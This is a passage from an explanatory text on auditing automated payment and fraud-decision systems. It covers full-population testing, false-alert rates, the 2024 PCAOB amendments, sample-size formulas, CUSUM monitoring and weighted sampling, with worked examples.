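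Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2013), in *The case for process mining in auditing*, list coverage of the whole population first among the benefits of process mining. There is some evidence that this coverage helps. Researchers who applied process mining to purchasing data from a large global bank found payments without approval and breaches of both the separation of duties and the bank's own procedures. The bank's internal auditors had missed these problems when they examined the same data with conventional methods.

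*Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling* (Huang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on purchase transactions. Full testing identified problem transactions more effectively and more efficiently. Purchases suit full testing because a program can compare orders, invoices and payments. The result may not apply to fraud scores, because no second record shows whether a score is right.

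Audit firms have adopted these tools gradually. The average number of data-analysis tools per firm at six large US firms in global networks rose from about 13 in 2018 to about 18 in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). Less than 7% of the tools used artificial intelligence, blockchain or software that automates routine office steps. Auditors mainly used data analysis to identify risks, though some also used it to test every item in an account.

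The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, still considers it rarely practical to test every item in a population, but this depends on the test. An auditor can recalculate 2,000,000 fees when the rates and payments are in a database, but can't practically phone 2,000,000 shoppers to ask whether they made the purchase.

### Why complete coverage can still miss errors

A program could check all 2,000,000 fraud decisions against the 0.90 cut-off and report no exceptions, even if 2,000 of the declined shoppers were honest.

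The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, warns in paragraph 11 that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still fail to detect a material error. The auditor may choose a procedure that is unsuited to the purpose of the test, or may look at a document that contains an error and not recognise it. The standard calls this nonsampling risk, which includes every source of audit risk other than the use of a sample.

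The standard gives the example of testing what customers owe. Asking customers to confirm the debts in the company's books does not reliably reveal debts the company never recorded, however many customers the auditor asks. Full testing has the same limit if the log is incomplete.

The source of the program's data matters too. Suppose a shop's contract sets a 3% fee, but the firm enters 3.3% in its rate table. A program that recalculates fees from that table will get $1.32 on a $40 sale, which matches what the shop paid, so it will miss the overcharge. To find it, the auditor has to compare the table with the signed contracts. A firm with 5,000 shops would need 5,000 comparisons, far fewer than the number of payments, but they are much harder to automate if the contracts are scanned documents.

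An auditor can therefore use full testing for questions that have a clear rule and use people's time for the others. Even if the tests find no errors in fees, the auditor still needs a review of whether the fraud declines were sensible. That review needs a person, or a machine reviewer whose accuracy someone has tested.

### When most alerts are false

Some full tests look for actions that resemble past errors instead of checking each action against an exact rule. These tests can raise more alerts than anyone can investigate.

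Suppose 200 of the month's 2,000,000 reconciliation matches are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong matches and mistakenly flags 0.5% of the correct ones:

- Real alerts: 200 × 80% = 160
- False alerts: 1,999,800 × 0.5% = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are real: 160 ÷ 10,159 = 1.6%

A reviewer would look at about 63 alerts for each real error. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take 847 hours, the work of more than five full-time employees, and would still miss 40 errors. Reviewers would probably also miss some of the 160 flagged errors because of approval fatigue.

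The share of alerts that are real is low mostly because errors are rare. If 20,000 matches were wrong, the same detector would raise 16,000 real alerts and 9,900 false ones, so 62% would be real. A supplier who tests a detector on data with many errors can therefore truthfully report a higher share than the example firm would get.

A second filter can help if it uses different evidence from the detector. Suppose the detector flags unusual amounts, and the second filter compares each flagged match with the acquirer's own payment reference, keeping 90% of the real alerts and removing 95% of the false ones. A filter that rechecked the amounts might keep as many real alerts but remove only half of the false ones, because the same features would lead to many of the same errors.

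| Method | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 160 | 9,999 | 1.6% | 40 |
| With a filter that uses different evidence | 144 | 500 | 22% | 56 |
| With a filter that uses the same evidence | 144 | 5,000 | 2.8% | 56 |

With different evidence, the work falls from 847 hours to about 54, but the firm misses 16 more errors. It should check a few of the discarded alerts to see whether it is missing more than that.

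In a discussion published by the BPM Conference, an academic meeting on business processes, process mining researcher Mieke Jans acknowledged that comparing a full log with the prescribed process reveals more deviations than people can inspect. The auditor then has to inspect only a sample of the deviations or sort them with help from software.

Sorting works best when many alerts have the same explanation. In a PCAOB example, an auditor finds differences between customers' invoices and their payments. Exchange rate changes explain the differences, the contracts allow for them, and the company has accounted for them properly. The auditor may then be able to investigate the differences as a group, but grouping may not be appropriate if the items are unrelated.

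Suppose 9,600 of the example firm's 10,159 alerts fall into 20 groups, and the auditor needs four hours to investigate each group. The auditor then spends 80 hours on the groups and 47 on the remaining 559 alerts, for a total of 127 hours, without discarding any alert in advance.

Alerts grouped by a shared feature may have different causes. If the auditor clears every alert on a payment in euros, they will miss any real errors among them. It would be safer to recalculate each payment at the contract's exchange rate and clear only the alerts where the rate explains the whole difference.

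### The PCAOB's 2024 amendments

In June 2024 the PCAOB changed its standards to deal with "technology-assisted analysis", its term for using software tools to analyse electronic information. The changes apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so the first for a company with a calendar financial year is the 2026 audit. In October 2026, therefore, no full-year audit had yet been completed that could show how well the changes worked.

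The amendments do not require auditors to use these tools, and they do not set specific rules for artificial intelligence. They respond to problems the PCAOB found in its inspections. Some auditors had not properly evaluated whether data from the company was relevant and reliable, and some had not properly evaluated the items their analysis flagged.

Under the new paragraph 49 of AS 2301, the standard on responding to risks, an auditor who investigates flagged items should determine whether they point to errors in the accounts or to weak controls. The auditor has to consider the items individually and together. Ten unexplained fee differences of 20 cents are trivial amounts, but they may show that nobody checks the rate table. The standard leaves the method and amount of investigation to the auditor.

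Under paragraph 50, an auditor who selects specific items, such as all treasury moves above $50,000, should also consider whether the remaining items could contain a material error. If there is a reasonable possibility that they do, the auditor should test them too.

Another change concerns tests with more than one purpose. An auditor might analyse all supplier payments to see how much went to new suppliers, which helps identify risks, and match every payment to an order and an invoice, which tests whether the expenses were real. The auditor can use the same analysis for both purposes but has to achieve each one.

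Some audit firms asked whether a full test that flags nothing is enough evidence alone. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer. For instance, if a program matches every invoiced quantity to a shipped quantity, the auditor may also need to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments. This seems right, because both quantities come from the company's own records and could be wrong in the same way.

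### Trouble over outside data

The most disputed change was paragraph 10A of AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence. It covers electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor, such as bank records and customers' orders. The auditor should:

1. Understand where the information came from and what the company did to it.
2. Test whether the company has changed it, or test the controls over how the company receives, stores and processes it.

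Commenters told the SEC that the second step needed clarifying. When the SEC approved the amendments in August 2024, it encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance. Nearly a year later, the Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents US public company auditors, complained that none had appeared. It asked for a one-year delay to paragraph 10A, arguing that auditors could read it in a way that would add significant cost without enough benefit. Its members would pay some of that cost, but the SEC had already recognised the need for guidance.

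The PCAOB kept the date but narrowed how it would enforce the paragraph. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), issued in September, allows an auditor to skip separate testing in the second step only if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a "remote possibility" that someone has changed the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. That conclusion depends on the risk of error, the importance of the information and the results of other audit work. The first step still applies.

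The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) followed in October with three worked examples. In the low-risk example, suppliers send invoices as PDF files, which the company stores unchanged. Each invoice is a small part of the total, so the auditor does not need to test separately for changes. In another, the auditor compares the tax rates in a company's file with those on the tax authorities' websites, which is also enough to show that the rates are reliable.

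The remaining example is closest to a payment firm's situation. An auditor uses software to compare all of a company's settled sales with customer payments from an automatic bank feed. The company's accounting system converts the feed into its own format, so the auditor has to test the data. The auditor can compare a selection of the receipts with bank statements already found to be reliable, or test the company's controls over the feed.

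Suppose a fault in the example firm's conversion program makes it fill in the amount the firm expected whenever the acquirer's file is missing one. All 1,940,000 approved payments could then match, including some for which the acquirer paid nothing. Comparing a few hundred entries with the original files might reveal the fault if it was common. The full test is therefore only as reliable as this much smaller one.

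### From one error to every affected customer

Full testing is especially useful after someone confirms a single error. Suppose a shop complains in August that the example firm charged it $1.40 on a $40 debit card payment. That is 3.5%, the contract rate for foreign credit cards. The rate for debit cards is 3%, so the fee should have been $1.20.

1. **Confirm the error.** The auditor checks the signed contract and asks the acquirer what type of card it was. The firm's own label may be the mistake.
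2. **Find the cause.** The shopper used a foreign debit card. Engineers run the same payment through the old and new versions of the fee software, and only the version released on 1 June charges $1.40. It treats foreign debit cards as credit cards.
3. **Search for the cause.** The firm lists every foreign debit card payment that the new version handled, 90,000 in three months. A search for other $1.40 fees would miss overcharges on payments of any amount except $40.
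4. **Recalculate each fee.** The firm applies the correct rate to every payment on the list and adds up the differences for each shop.
5. **Test the edges.** The firm also recalculates foreign debit card fees from before 1 June and after the repair. It checks whether any other system uses the same card labels.

The search works only if the log contains the software version and the card type. The last step matters because the first explanation may be incomplete. When Wells Fargo expanded its review, it found more borrowers who had been wrongly refused. If the example firm finds overcharges from 10 May, the June release cannot be the whole cause.

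The amount owed to each shop is:

amount owed = fees charged − correct fees − overcharges already returned

If the 90,000 payments average $40, the firm overcharged by an average of 20 cents on each, or $18,000 in total. If it has already returned the full fee on 15,000 of them because the shoppers sent the goods back, it still owes $15,000. This averages $12.50 per shop across 1,200 shops, but a travel agency with 20,000 of the payments would be owed $4,000. The contract or the law may also require interest.

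The firm should not offset one shop's overcharge with another's undercharge. If the same release undercharged other shops by $15,000, the firm's total revenue would be right, but it would still owe the overcharged shops their money.

A projection from a sample cannot replace this search. In an example from a PCAOB standard, an auditor examines one item in every 20, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole account. The estimate can help show whether the accounts are materially wrong, but it does not identify the customers to repay. Under the same standard, auditors should consider the nature and cause of errors as well as their number and size, and knowing the cause makes a full search possible.

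Wrong declines are harder to correct, because there is no fee to return. The firm can rescore every payment that the bad release declined and identify the 100,000 that the previous version would have approved. Shops' records might show that 70,000 of those shoppers paid with another card soon afterwards. The other 30,000 purchases, worth $1.2 million, may be lost sales. The shops would lose only their profit on those sales, and some shoppers may have come back later.

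For other errors, a new calculation can identify the affected customers but not what they are owed. Bank of America could have listed every claim its filter rejected, but it would still have had to investigate each one.

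## How many actions to sample

Software can list every wrong fee at the example firm, but a person has to investigate each fraud decline to judge whether it was right. The firm can investigate only a small part of the month's 2,000,000 fraud decisions. The number it needs to investigate depends mainly on how low an error rate the auditor wants to demonstrate.

### The size of a sample with no errors

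If 5% of decisions are wrong, a randomly chosen decision has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that two are both right is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and the chance that 59 are all right is about 4.8%. An auditor who examines 59 random decisions and finds no errors therefore has good evidence that the error rate is below 5%.

For a sample of n decisions, the auditor wants the chance of a clean result to be no more than 1 − confidence when errors occur at the tolerable rate:

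(1 − tolerable rate)^n = 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

The auditor rounds the answer up. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives nearly the same number. The table assumes five minutes per review and a reviewer who recognises every error.

| Tolerable rate | Clean sample needed at 95% confidence | Wrong decisions a month at that rate | Review time |
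|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 100,000 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 20,000 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 200 | 2,496 hours |

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2023), which examined sampling at seven large UK audit firms, defines 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the balance under test is not materially wrong. The formula shows only that a sample of this size would reveal at least one error 95% of the time if the error rate were at the limit. The difference matters when the auditor already has reason to expect errors. After a rushed software release, for example, 59 clean results leave a higher probability that the error rate exceeds the limit than they would after a quiet year.

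### The rates auditors accept

Paragraph 34 of the PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, suggests a tolerable rate of 5% "or possibly less" when the auditor plans to rely heavily on a control and the sample is the only test of it. If the auditor plans to rely less on the control, or has other tests of it, 10% or more may be reasonable.

Large firms work within much the same range. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts of six international audit firms. The five that gave figures for tests of controls set tolerable deviation rates of 5% to 10% and nearly always planned for no deviations. At the 90% to 95% confidence most of them used, these settings require samples of 22 to 59. The FRC found samples of 10 to 60 for controls that operate many times a day, although firms seldom used either extreme. If a sample of ten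 contains no deviations, the auditor can conclude with 90% confidence only that the deviation rate is below 21%.

These rates are less lax than they look, because many deviations do no harm. If only one in 50 payments with a missing signature is wrong, a 5% deviation rate means 0.1% of payments are wrong.

That reasoning does not apply when an auditor samples fraud decisions to look for wrong declines, because each error means the firm refused a shopper it should have accepted. A tolerable rate of 5% would allow 100,000 wrong declines a month, as many as the bad software release produced. A smaller fault that affected 2,000 payments would have a 5.7% chance of appearing in a sample of 59. If the fault continued and the auditor drew a new sample every month, finding the first error would take about 17 months on average.

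Christensen and colleagues also report that firms sample automated controls less often than manual ones. A few test cases may be enough for a fixed matching rule. For a fraud model, the auditor should start from the number of wrong declines the firm could accept and convert it into a rate. A limit of 2,000 a month, for example, is a rate of 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that limit, the auditor would need to review 2,995 actions and find no errors.

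### Why population size hardly changes the sample

The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the US accountants' professional body, shows that population size has little effect on sample size. With a tolerable error rate of 5% and an expected rate of about 1%, the sample is 87 items for a population of 500 and 93 for a population of either 5,000 or 100,000. The FRC found that most of the firms it reviewed still build on the AICPA's approach.

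The required sample barely grows as the population grows, because the chance that a random draw finds an error depends on the share of items that are wrong, not on how many items there are. Population size matters only when the sample is a noticeable part of the population.

The same error rate produces far more errors in a larger population. At 5%, a clerk who approves 500 payments a month makes 25 mistakes, while the example firm's software makes 100,000. To check that neither made more than 25 mistakes, an auditor would have to examine about 11% of each one's payments. That is 56 of the clerk's payments, but about 226,000 of the software's, which would take nearly 19,000 hours to review. Auditors can use small samples for large populations only because they limit the rate of errors rather than the number.

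### When the sample contains an error

Software that makes 2,000,000 decisions a month will almost certainly get some of them wrong. If the tolerable error rate is 0.1% and the software's true rate is half that, 0.05%, a sample of 2,995 decisions has only a 22% chance of containing no errors, so an auditor who required an error-free sample would usually reject software that met the standard.

The remedy is to plan for a few errors and draw a larger sample. These are the sizes at 95% confidence:

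| Errors the auditor will accept | Sample for a 5% tolerable rate | Sample for a 0.1% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | about 6,290 |
| 4 | 181 | about 9,150 |

Such numbers are far outside normal practice. One table in the AICPA's guide includes samples of 234 and 361, but a footnote warns that the table isn't meant to suggest such large tests would be worth their cost.

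The PCAOB's standard gives an example of a 60-item sample with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. The result may be acceptable if the sample contains no deviations and unacceptable if it contains two or more, but the example does not cover a single deviation. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19% of the time, so finding one is weak support for relying on the control.

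Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allow the auditor to double the sample after a deviation and accept the control if the added items have no deviations. For a first sample of 59, this raises the risk of accepting a control with a 5% deviation rate only from 4.8% to 5.6%. The risk grows further if the auditor keeps adding items until the result looks good. An expert at another firm said its auditors typically do not extend the sample, because they would probably find more deviations.

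When software makes an error, the first step should be to trace its cause, as with the foreign debit card fees. Missing records matter too, because under the PCAOB's standard a selected item ordinarily counts as a deviation if the auditor cannot examine it by any suitable method. One missing log entry can therefore cause a sample of 59 to fail.

### Errors with a common cause

A simple random sample from a month that has ended is still valid when the errors share a common cause. By then every decision is already right or wrong, and a wrong one is as likely to be picked as a right one. A sample of 59 has the same 5.7% chance of including at least one of 2,000 wrong declines whether they all happened on one afternoon or were spread evenly over the month.

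Selecting items at a fixed interval can lose this protection, a problem that random selection avoids. The AICPA's guide describes a payroll that lists workers in teams of ten, with each team's leader first. Taking every tenth name produces either all the team leaders or none of them. Similarly, if the example firm assigns payments to eight servers in turn, every 1,000th payment comes from the same server, because 1,000 is a multiple of eight. An auditor using that interval could miss a fault on one of the other seven servers, like the one at Knight Capital.

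The period sampled also matters. In its standard, the PCAOB prefers a method that can select items from the whole period under audit. But if the auditor draws only 59 payments from a year's 24 million, the sample has a 22% chance of including at least one of the 100,000 wrong declines made in a single month. Drawing all 59 from that month would raise the chance to 95%. Drawing 59 from every month covers the whole year and keeps the 95% chance, but requires 708 reviews.

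An auditor can project a sample's result only to the payments that had a chance of selection, so one month's result cannot support a conclusion about the next. A clean sample from March gives no statistical assurance about a model the firm installs on 1 April. Changing the model partway through a month also weakens the evidence. If a new model runs for the last ten days of a 30-day month, it will have made only about 1,000 of the 2,995 sampled decisions. If all of those are right, they support an error rate below 0.3% for the new model, not below 0.1%.

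### What batches cost

Auditors may prefer to review actions in batches because opening one shop's file and checking 50 payments in it is quicker than opening 50 files. But payments in the same batch often share a cause, so the second payment adds less information than the first. In an extreme case from the AICPA's guide, an auditor examines every voucher from three days of the year. According to the guide, this sample has three sampling units, not hundreds, and so few are generally inadequate.

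Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of items in each batch and r is the correlation, which measures how alike items in the same batch are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than items from different batches, to 1, when each batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the number of items sampled by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide the same precision.

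For a sample of 600 payments in 12 batches of 50, with a correlation of 0.2 between payments in the same batch, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The sample therefore gives about as precise an estimate as 56 independently sampled payments.

| Correlation within a batch | What 600 payments are worth in batches of 50 | What they are worth in batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 174 | 500 |
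| 0.2 | 56 | 333 |
| 1 | 12 | 120 |

The time saved by checking payments in batches may not make up for the information lost. If opening a file takes 20 minutes and checking a payment takes two, checking the 12 large batches takes 24 hours. Checking 60 payments from 60 different files takes 22 hours and provides slightly more information.

The auditor has to estimate the correlation from earlier errors, because a clean sample contains no evidence about it. The formula measures the precision of an estimated error rate, so using its result in the clean-sample formula is an approximation, but it is still much safer than treating the 600 payments as independent.

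### Watching the error rate from day to day

A monthly sample can reveal a fault only after the month has ended. The firm can instead review a random selection every day and watch for a rise in errors. Suppose reviewers check 200 fraud decisions a day. At the normal error rate of 0.1%, they find an average of 0.2 errors a day. If a fault raises the rate to 1%, the average rises to two.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total across days, because two errors today are stronger evidence of a problem if there were also two yesterday. At the end of each day, the reviewers add that day's errors to the total and subtract 1. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. If it reaches 3, they raise an alarm.

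| Day | Errors among 200 decisions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1 |
| Thursday | 1 | 1 |
| Friday | 3 | 3 (alarm) |

The number subtracted must be between the normal average of 0.2 and the faulty average of 2. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives a more exact version. For these rates, each error would add ln(1% / 0.1%), or about 2.30, and each correct decision would subtract about 0.009. The total would then hold steady at 0.78 errors a day. Rounding 0.78 up to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

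Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, describe the two usual measures of such a method: the average time between false alarms, and the average delay before it detects a real change. For the example firm, with the total at zero when the fault begins, they work out as follows:

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate rises to 1% |
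|---|---|---|
| Running total reaches 2 | about 690 days | 2.5 days |
| Running total reaches 3 | about 9,400 days | 3.5 days |
| Four errors in a single day, with no running total | about 18,000 days | 7 days |

A limit of 3 seems a good choice here, because one extra day of delay cuts false alarms from about one every two years to one every 26 years. The software would still wrongly decline about 2,300 payments during the 3.5-day delay. If the reviewers work a week behind, the delay grows by a week.

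Methods that carry information forward also performed better in medical simulations. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compared ways to detect that doctors had begun ordering more unnecessary bone scans. A chart that used each quarter's data separately took 23 quarters on average, while two CUSUM charts took about seven and a moving average that gave recent results more weight took 5.5.

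Small rises are much harder to detect. If the fault tripled the firm's error rate to 0.3%, the chart with a limit of 3 would take about 85 days to raise an alarm, and the software would wrongly decline about 17,000 payments in that time. A lower limit or more daily reviews would shorten the delay, but the first would cause more false alarms and the second would take more work.

The chart also depends on knowing the normal rate. If that rate is really 0.2%, false alarms come about every 450 days, not every 9,400. Ross and colleagues developed a method that does not need the normal rate. It splits the record at every possible point, compares the share of errors before and after, and raises an alarm if the largest difference passes a threshold. In simulations it performed about as well as the best CUSUM chart, but it raises alarms less readily when errors are rare. When they set it to give a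 false alarm every 500 observations on average, it gave one around every 1,000 at an error rate of 1%. At 0.1% false alarms would probably be even further apart than intended, so the firm would have to test the method first.

The daily reviews can also serve as the monthly sample. Over 30 days they cover 6,000 decisions and take about 500 hours. If reviewers find six errors among them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the month's error rate was below about 0.2%, or 4,000 wrong decisions. The sample would need small adjustments if some days were much busier than others.

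### When other evidence can make up for a small sample

Auditors have a reasonable reply to the complaint that 59 items are too few. They do not rely on one sample, as a market researcher might, but combine it with tests of controls, comparisons of totals and other work. An appendix to the PCAOB's standard expresses this idea as a formula for tests of recorded amounts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × sampling risk

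Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. The next term is the chance that the firm's controls miss the error, and the one after that is the chance that the auditor's other tests, such as comparisons of totals, miss it. Sampling risk here is the chance that the sample fails to reveal it.

Suppose the auditor of the example firm's reconciliation matches accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%. If the controls would miss half of material errors and comparisons of totals would miss 30%, the sample's risk of missing them can be as high as 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. At a tolerable error rate of 0.1%, the auditor then needs an error-free sample of 1,099 matches instead of 2,995.

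The multiplication works only if the checks fail independently. In the earlier example, software matched 500 deposits of $40 to the wrong sales, and the total was still correct to the cent. Comparing totals would always miss that fault, so analytical risk would be 100%, not 30%, and the sample would have to be 2,302 actions. If the firm's own control also compared only totals, the sample would go back to 2,995.

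In *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, Durney, Elder and Glover found that errors in accounting data had become smaller and less frequent than in earlier research, and that auditors were using larger samples. They conclude that past criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious concern in most applications. This offers some support for current practice with ordinary accounting records, but it does not show that 59 items are enough to find a rare fault in a fraud model.

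Auditors can also give other evidence too much credit. The FRC's inspectors found teams that overstated what they had learned from other work and then selected too few items to reach a conclusion. The teams usually didn't explain why they thought the other work provided assurance. The FRC acknowledges that this is difficult to judge, because procedures without a statistical basis have no natural confidence level.

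Some smaller firms also cap their sample sizes. *FRC's thematic review of audit sampling*, published by ICAS, the Scottish accountants' professional body, reports that ICAS monitors regularly find such caps, although large firms generally no longer allow them. With a tolerable rate of 0.1%, a cap of 60 items would reduce the confidence from 95% to about 6%. The auditor would then need other evidence for nearly all the assurance, but the cap would apply even if there were no other evidence.

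The reply from practice therefore holds for the example firm's fees, because a program can recalculate every fee and the sample only has to test the contract rates used in the calculation. It is much weaker for wrong declines, which don't show up in the books or the settlement files. An auditor who reviews 299 fraud decisions and finds no errors should report an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, and add that this could still mean almost 20,000 wrong decisions a month.

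## Which actions to sample

The samples in the last section gave every fraud decision the same chance of selection. An auditor can also choose actions by their value or by how risky they look, or sample at random but give riskier-looking actions a higher chance of selection. The right choice depends on whether the auditor wants to test the accounts, find errors or estimate how many errors there are.

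### Giving every dollar the same chance

In monetary unit sampling, each dollar has an equal chance of selection, so a $400 payment is ten times as likely to be sampled as a $40 one. The AICPA's guide calls this probability-proportional-to-size sampling and describes it as most useful when the auditor expects few errors.

Suppose the auditor tests the example firm's $80 million of monthly payments. The tolerable misstatement, meaning the largest total error the auditor would accept in these payments, is $1 million. For a 5% risk of accepting payments with an error that large, the guide gives a factor of 3.0:

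sampling interval = $1,000,000 / 3.0 = $333,333

sample size = $80,000,000 / $333,333 = 240

Software picks a random starting point within the first $333,333, say the 120,000th dollar. It adds up the payments in order and selects the one that contains that dollar, then the one that contains every 333,333rd dollar after it. About one in 8,333 of the $40 payments is selected, and any item larger than $333,333 is certain to be. The same settings would select about 240 of the firm's 1,000 treasury moves, which also total $80 million.

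To project an error, the auditor works out what share of the recorded payment is wrong and applies that share to the whole interval. If the firm recorded $40 for a payment that should have been $30, 25% of the recorded amount is wrong, and the projected error is 25% of $333,333, or $83,333.

Now suppose a fault overcharges shoppers by 20 cents on 500,000 payments. These payments make up a quarter of the money, so about 60 of them enter the sample. Each is off by 0.5%, which projects to an error of $1,667, or $100,000 for all 60. That total matches the actual overcharge, but it is only a tenth of the tolerable misstatement. The PCAOB's sampling standard gives an example in which the auditor can accept a projected error of $10,000 against a limit of $50,000, so the overcharge would probably pass too.

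The AICPA's guide has a stricter test, which adds an allowance for sampling error to the projection. With a sample of 240 payments, the total is about $1.12 million, so the test fails. But an auditor who expected $100,000 of errors would have planned a sample of 286, and the total would then be about $960,000, which passes.

Passing may be the right answer for the accounts, but the shoppers would still lose $1.2 million if the fault lasted a year. Sixty identical errors almost certainly have a common cause, so the auditor should ask the firm to find every affected payment, whatever the projection.

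Monetary unit sampling is worse at finding harm that involves little money. If the firm wrongly freezes 40 payments of $300 each, or $12,000 in total, the sample has only about a 3.5% chance of including any of them. The table compares this method with a random sample of 240 payments in which each payment is equally likely to be chosen.

| Fault | Chance of detection, each dollar equal | Chance of detection, each payment equal |
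|---|---|---|
| 20-cent overcharge on 500,000 payments | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| One wrong payment of $50,000 | 15% | 0.01% |
| 40 frozen payments of $300 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 wrong declines that the firm records at $0 | 0% | 21% |

The last row shows the most serious problem. An item recorded at zero contains no dollars to select, so the guide tells auditors to test such items separately. Refunds also need a separate test if the firm records them as negative amounts. The method is also weak at finding understatements, because a $400 payment recorded as $40 is only as likely to be selected as a real $40 payment.

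### Starting with the riskiest actions

An auditor who mainly wants to find errors can have software give each action a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and then review the highest-scoring actions first.

Ranking decisions by a score and reviewing the highest first can save a lot of work. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by a score for bias. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates harmed by biased decisions, compared with 6% for a random selection of the same size. The top 1% alone contained half of the harmed candidates. Reviewing the next 4% found only a few more, so the score gave little help in finding the rest.

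The errors that a score misses are often ones the audited system made with high confidence. An auditor might first review declines with fraud scores just above the 0.90 cut-off, assuming these are the doubtful ones. An honest shopper whose postcode raised the score to 0.99 would then be near the bottom of the list. A separate risk model can also rank such errors low if it was trained on the same fraud reports or uses the same wrong card label.

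An auditor who checks mostly a language model's low-confidence answers will see too few of its confident mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions that combined text and images. All eight were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points. More confident answers did tend to be more accurate, so confidence is still useful for sorting answers into groups.

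Reviewing only the highest scores also gives no information about the other actions, which had no chance of selection.

### Correcting for unequal chances

The auditor can give risky actions a higher chance of selection without excluding the others. Each action then has a known inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. An error found where that probability is 5% stands for 20 errors, because the auditor would expect to see only one in 20 of them:

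estimated number of errors = sum of (1 / inclusion probability) for every error found

Suppose a risk score marks 20,000 of the month's 2,000,000 fraud decisions as high-risk, and the auditor reviews 1,000 decisions from each group.

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Errors each one stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 20,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
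| All others | 1,980,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,980 | 1,980 |

The corrected estimate is 2,780 errors. Without the correction, an auditor would divide 41 errors by 2,000 reviews, get a rate of 2.05% and report 41,000 errors, nearly 15 times as many. If the corrected figures are right, 71% of the errors are outside the group with high risk scores, and reviewing all 20,000 decisions in that group would miss them.

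But most of the estimate depends on one error. At 95% confidence, finding one error in 1,000 decisions is consistent with anything from about 50 to 11,000 errors in the larger group. If the second reviewer's sample had happened to contain no errors, the estimate would have been 800.

Reviewing more decisions in the larger group would narrow this range. If the auditor reviewed 10,000 of them and found ten errors, the estimate for the group would still be 1,980 errors, but the range would be about 950 to 3,640. The extra 9,000 reviews would take 750 hours at five minutes each.

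Dividing the same 2,000 reviews differently costs nothing extra but involves a trade-off. The table assumes true error rates of 4% in the high-risk group and 0.1% elsewhere. The standard error is roughly how far a typical estimate would be from the truth.

| High-risk decisions reviewed | Others reviewed | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 80 | No estimate for the others |
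| 1,000 | 1,000 | 41 | 1,980 |
| 120 | 1,880 | 7 | 1,490 |
| 20 | 1,980 | 3 | 1,660 |

The equal split finds many more errors than the methods in the last two rows, but it gives a worse estimate of the total. Even the last row, which samples each group in proportion to its size, gives a better estimate. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they used 200 checked answers to estimate a model's accuracy. Their estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when they took an equal number of answers from each confidence group, and by 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to group size.

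Setting a separate sampling rate for each group of actions may bring only a modest reduction in human reviews. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), using separate rates for two groups instead of one shared rate reduced the number of reviews by at most 12.9%. The reduction was largest when a language model predicted people's ratings well in one group and poorly in the other.

### Using predictions without trusting them

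A model's predictions can also make the estimate more precise. The auditor adds up the model's predicted chance of error for all 2,000,000 decisions. For each sampled decision, the auditor then subtracts the prediction from the reviewer's finding, divides the difference by the inclusion probability and adds this correction to the total. If the predictions add up to 2,000 errors and the corrections to 780, the estimate is 2,780.

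*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this type of estimate is correct on average even if the prediction model is wrong, as long as the auditor fixes the inclusion probabilities before drawing the sample and the reviewers' findings are right. A bad model can still make any single estimate less precise.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar method for accounts. The auditor examines one transaction at a time and updates a range for the share of the money that is misstated. The range remains valid whenever the auditor stops, which avoids the problem of adding items until the result looks good. Accurate predictions let the auditor stop sooner, and the method gradually gives less weight to predictions that are unrelated to the real errors.

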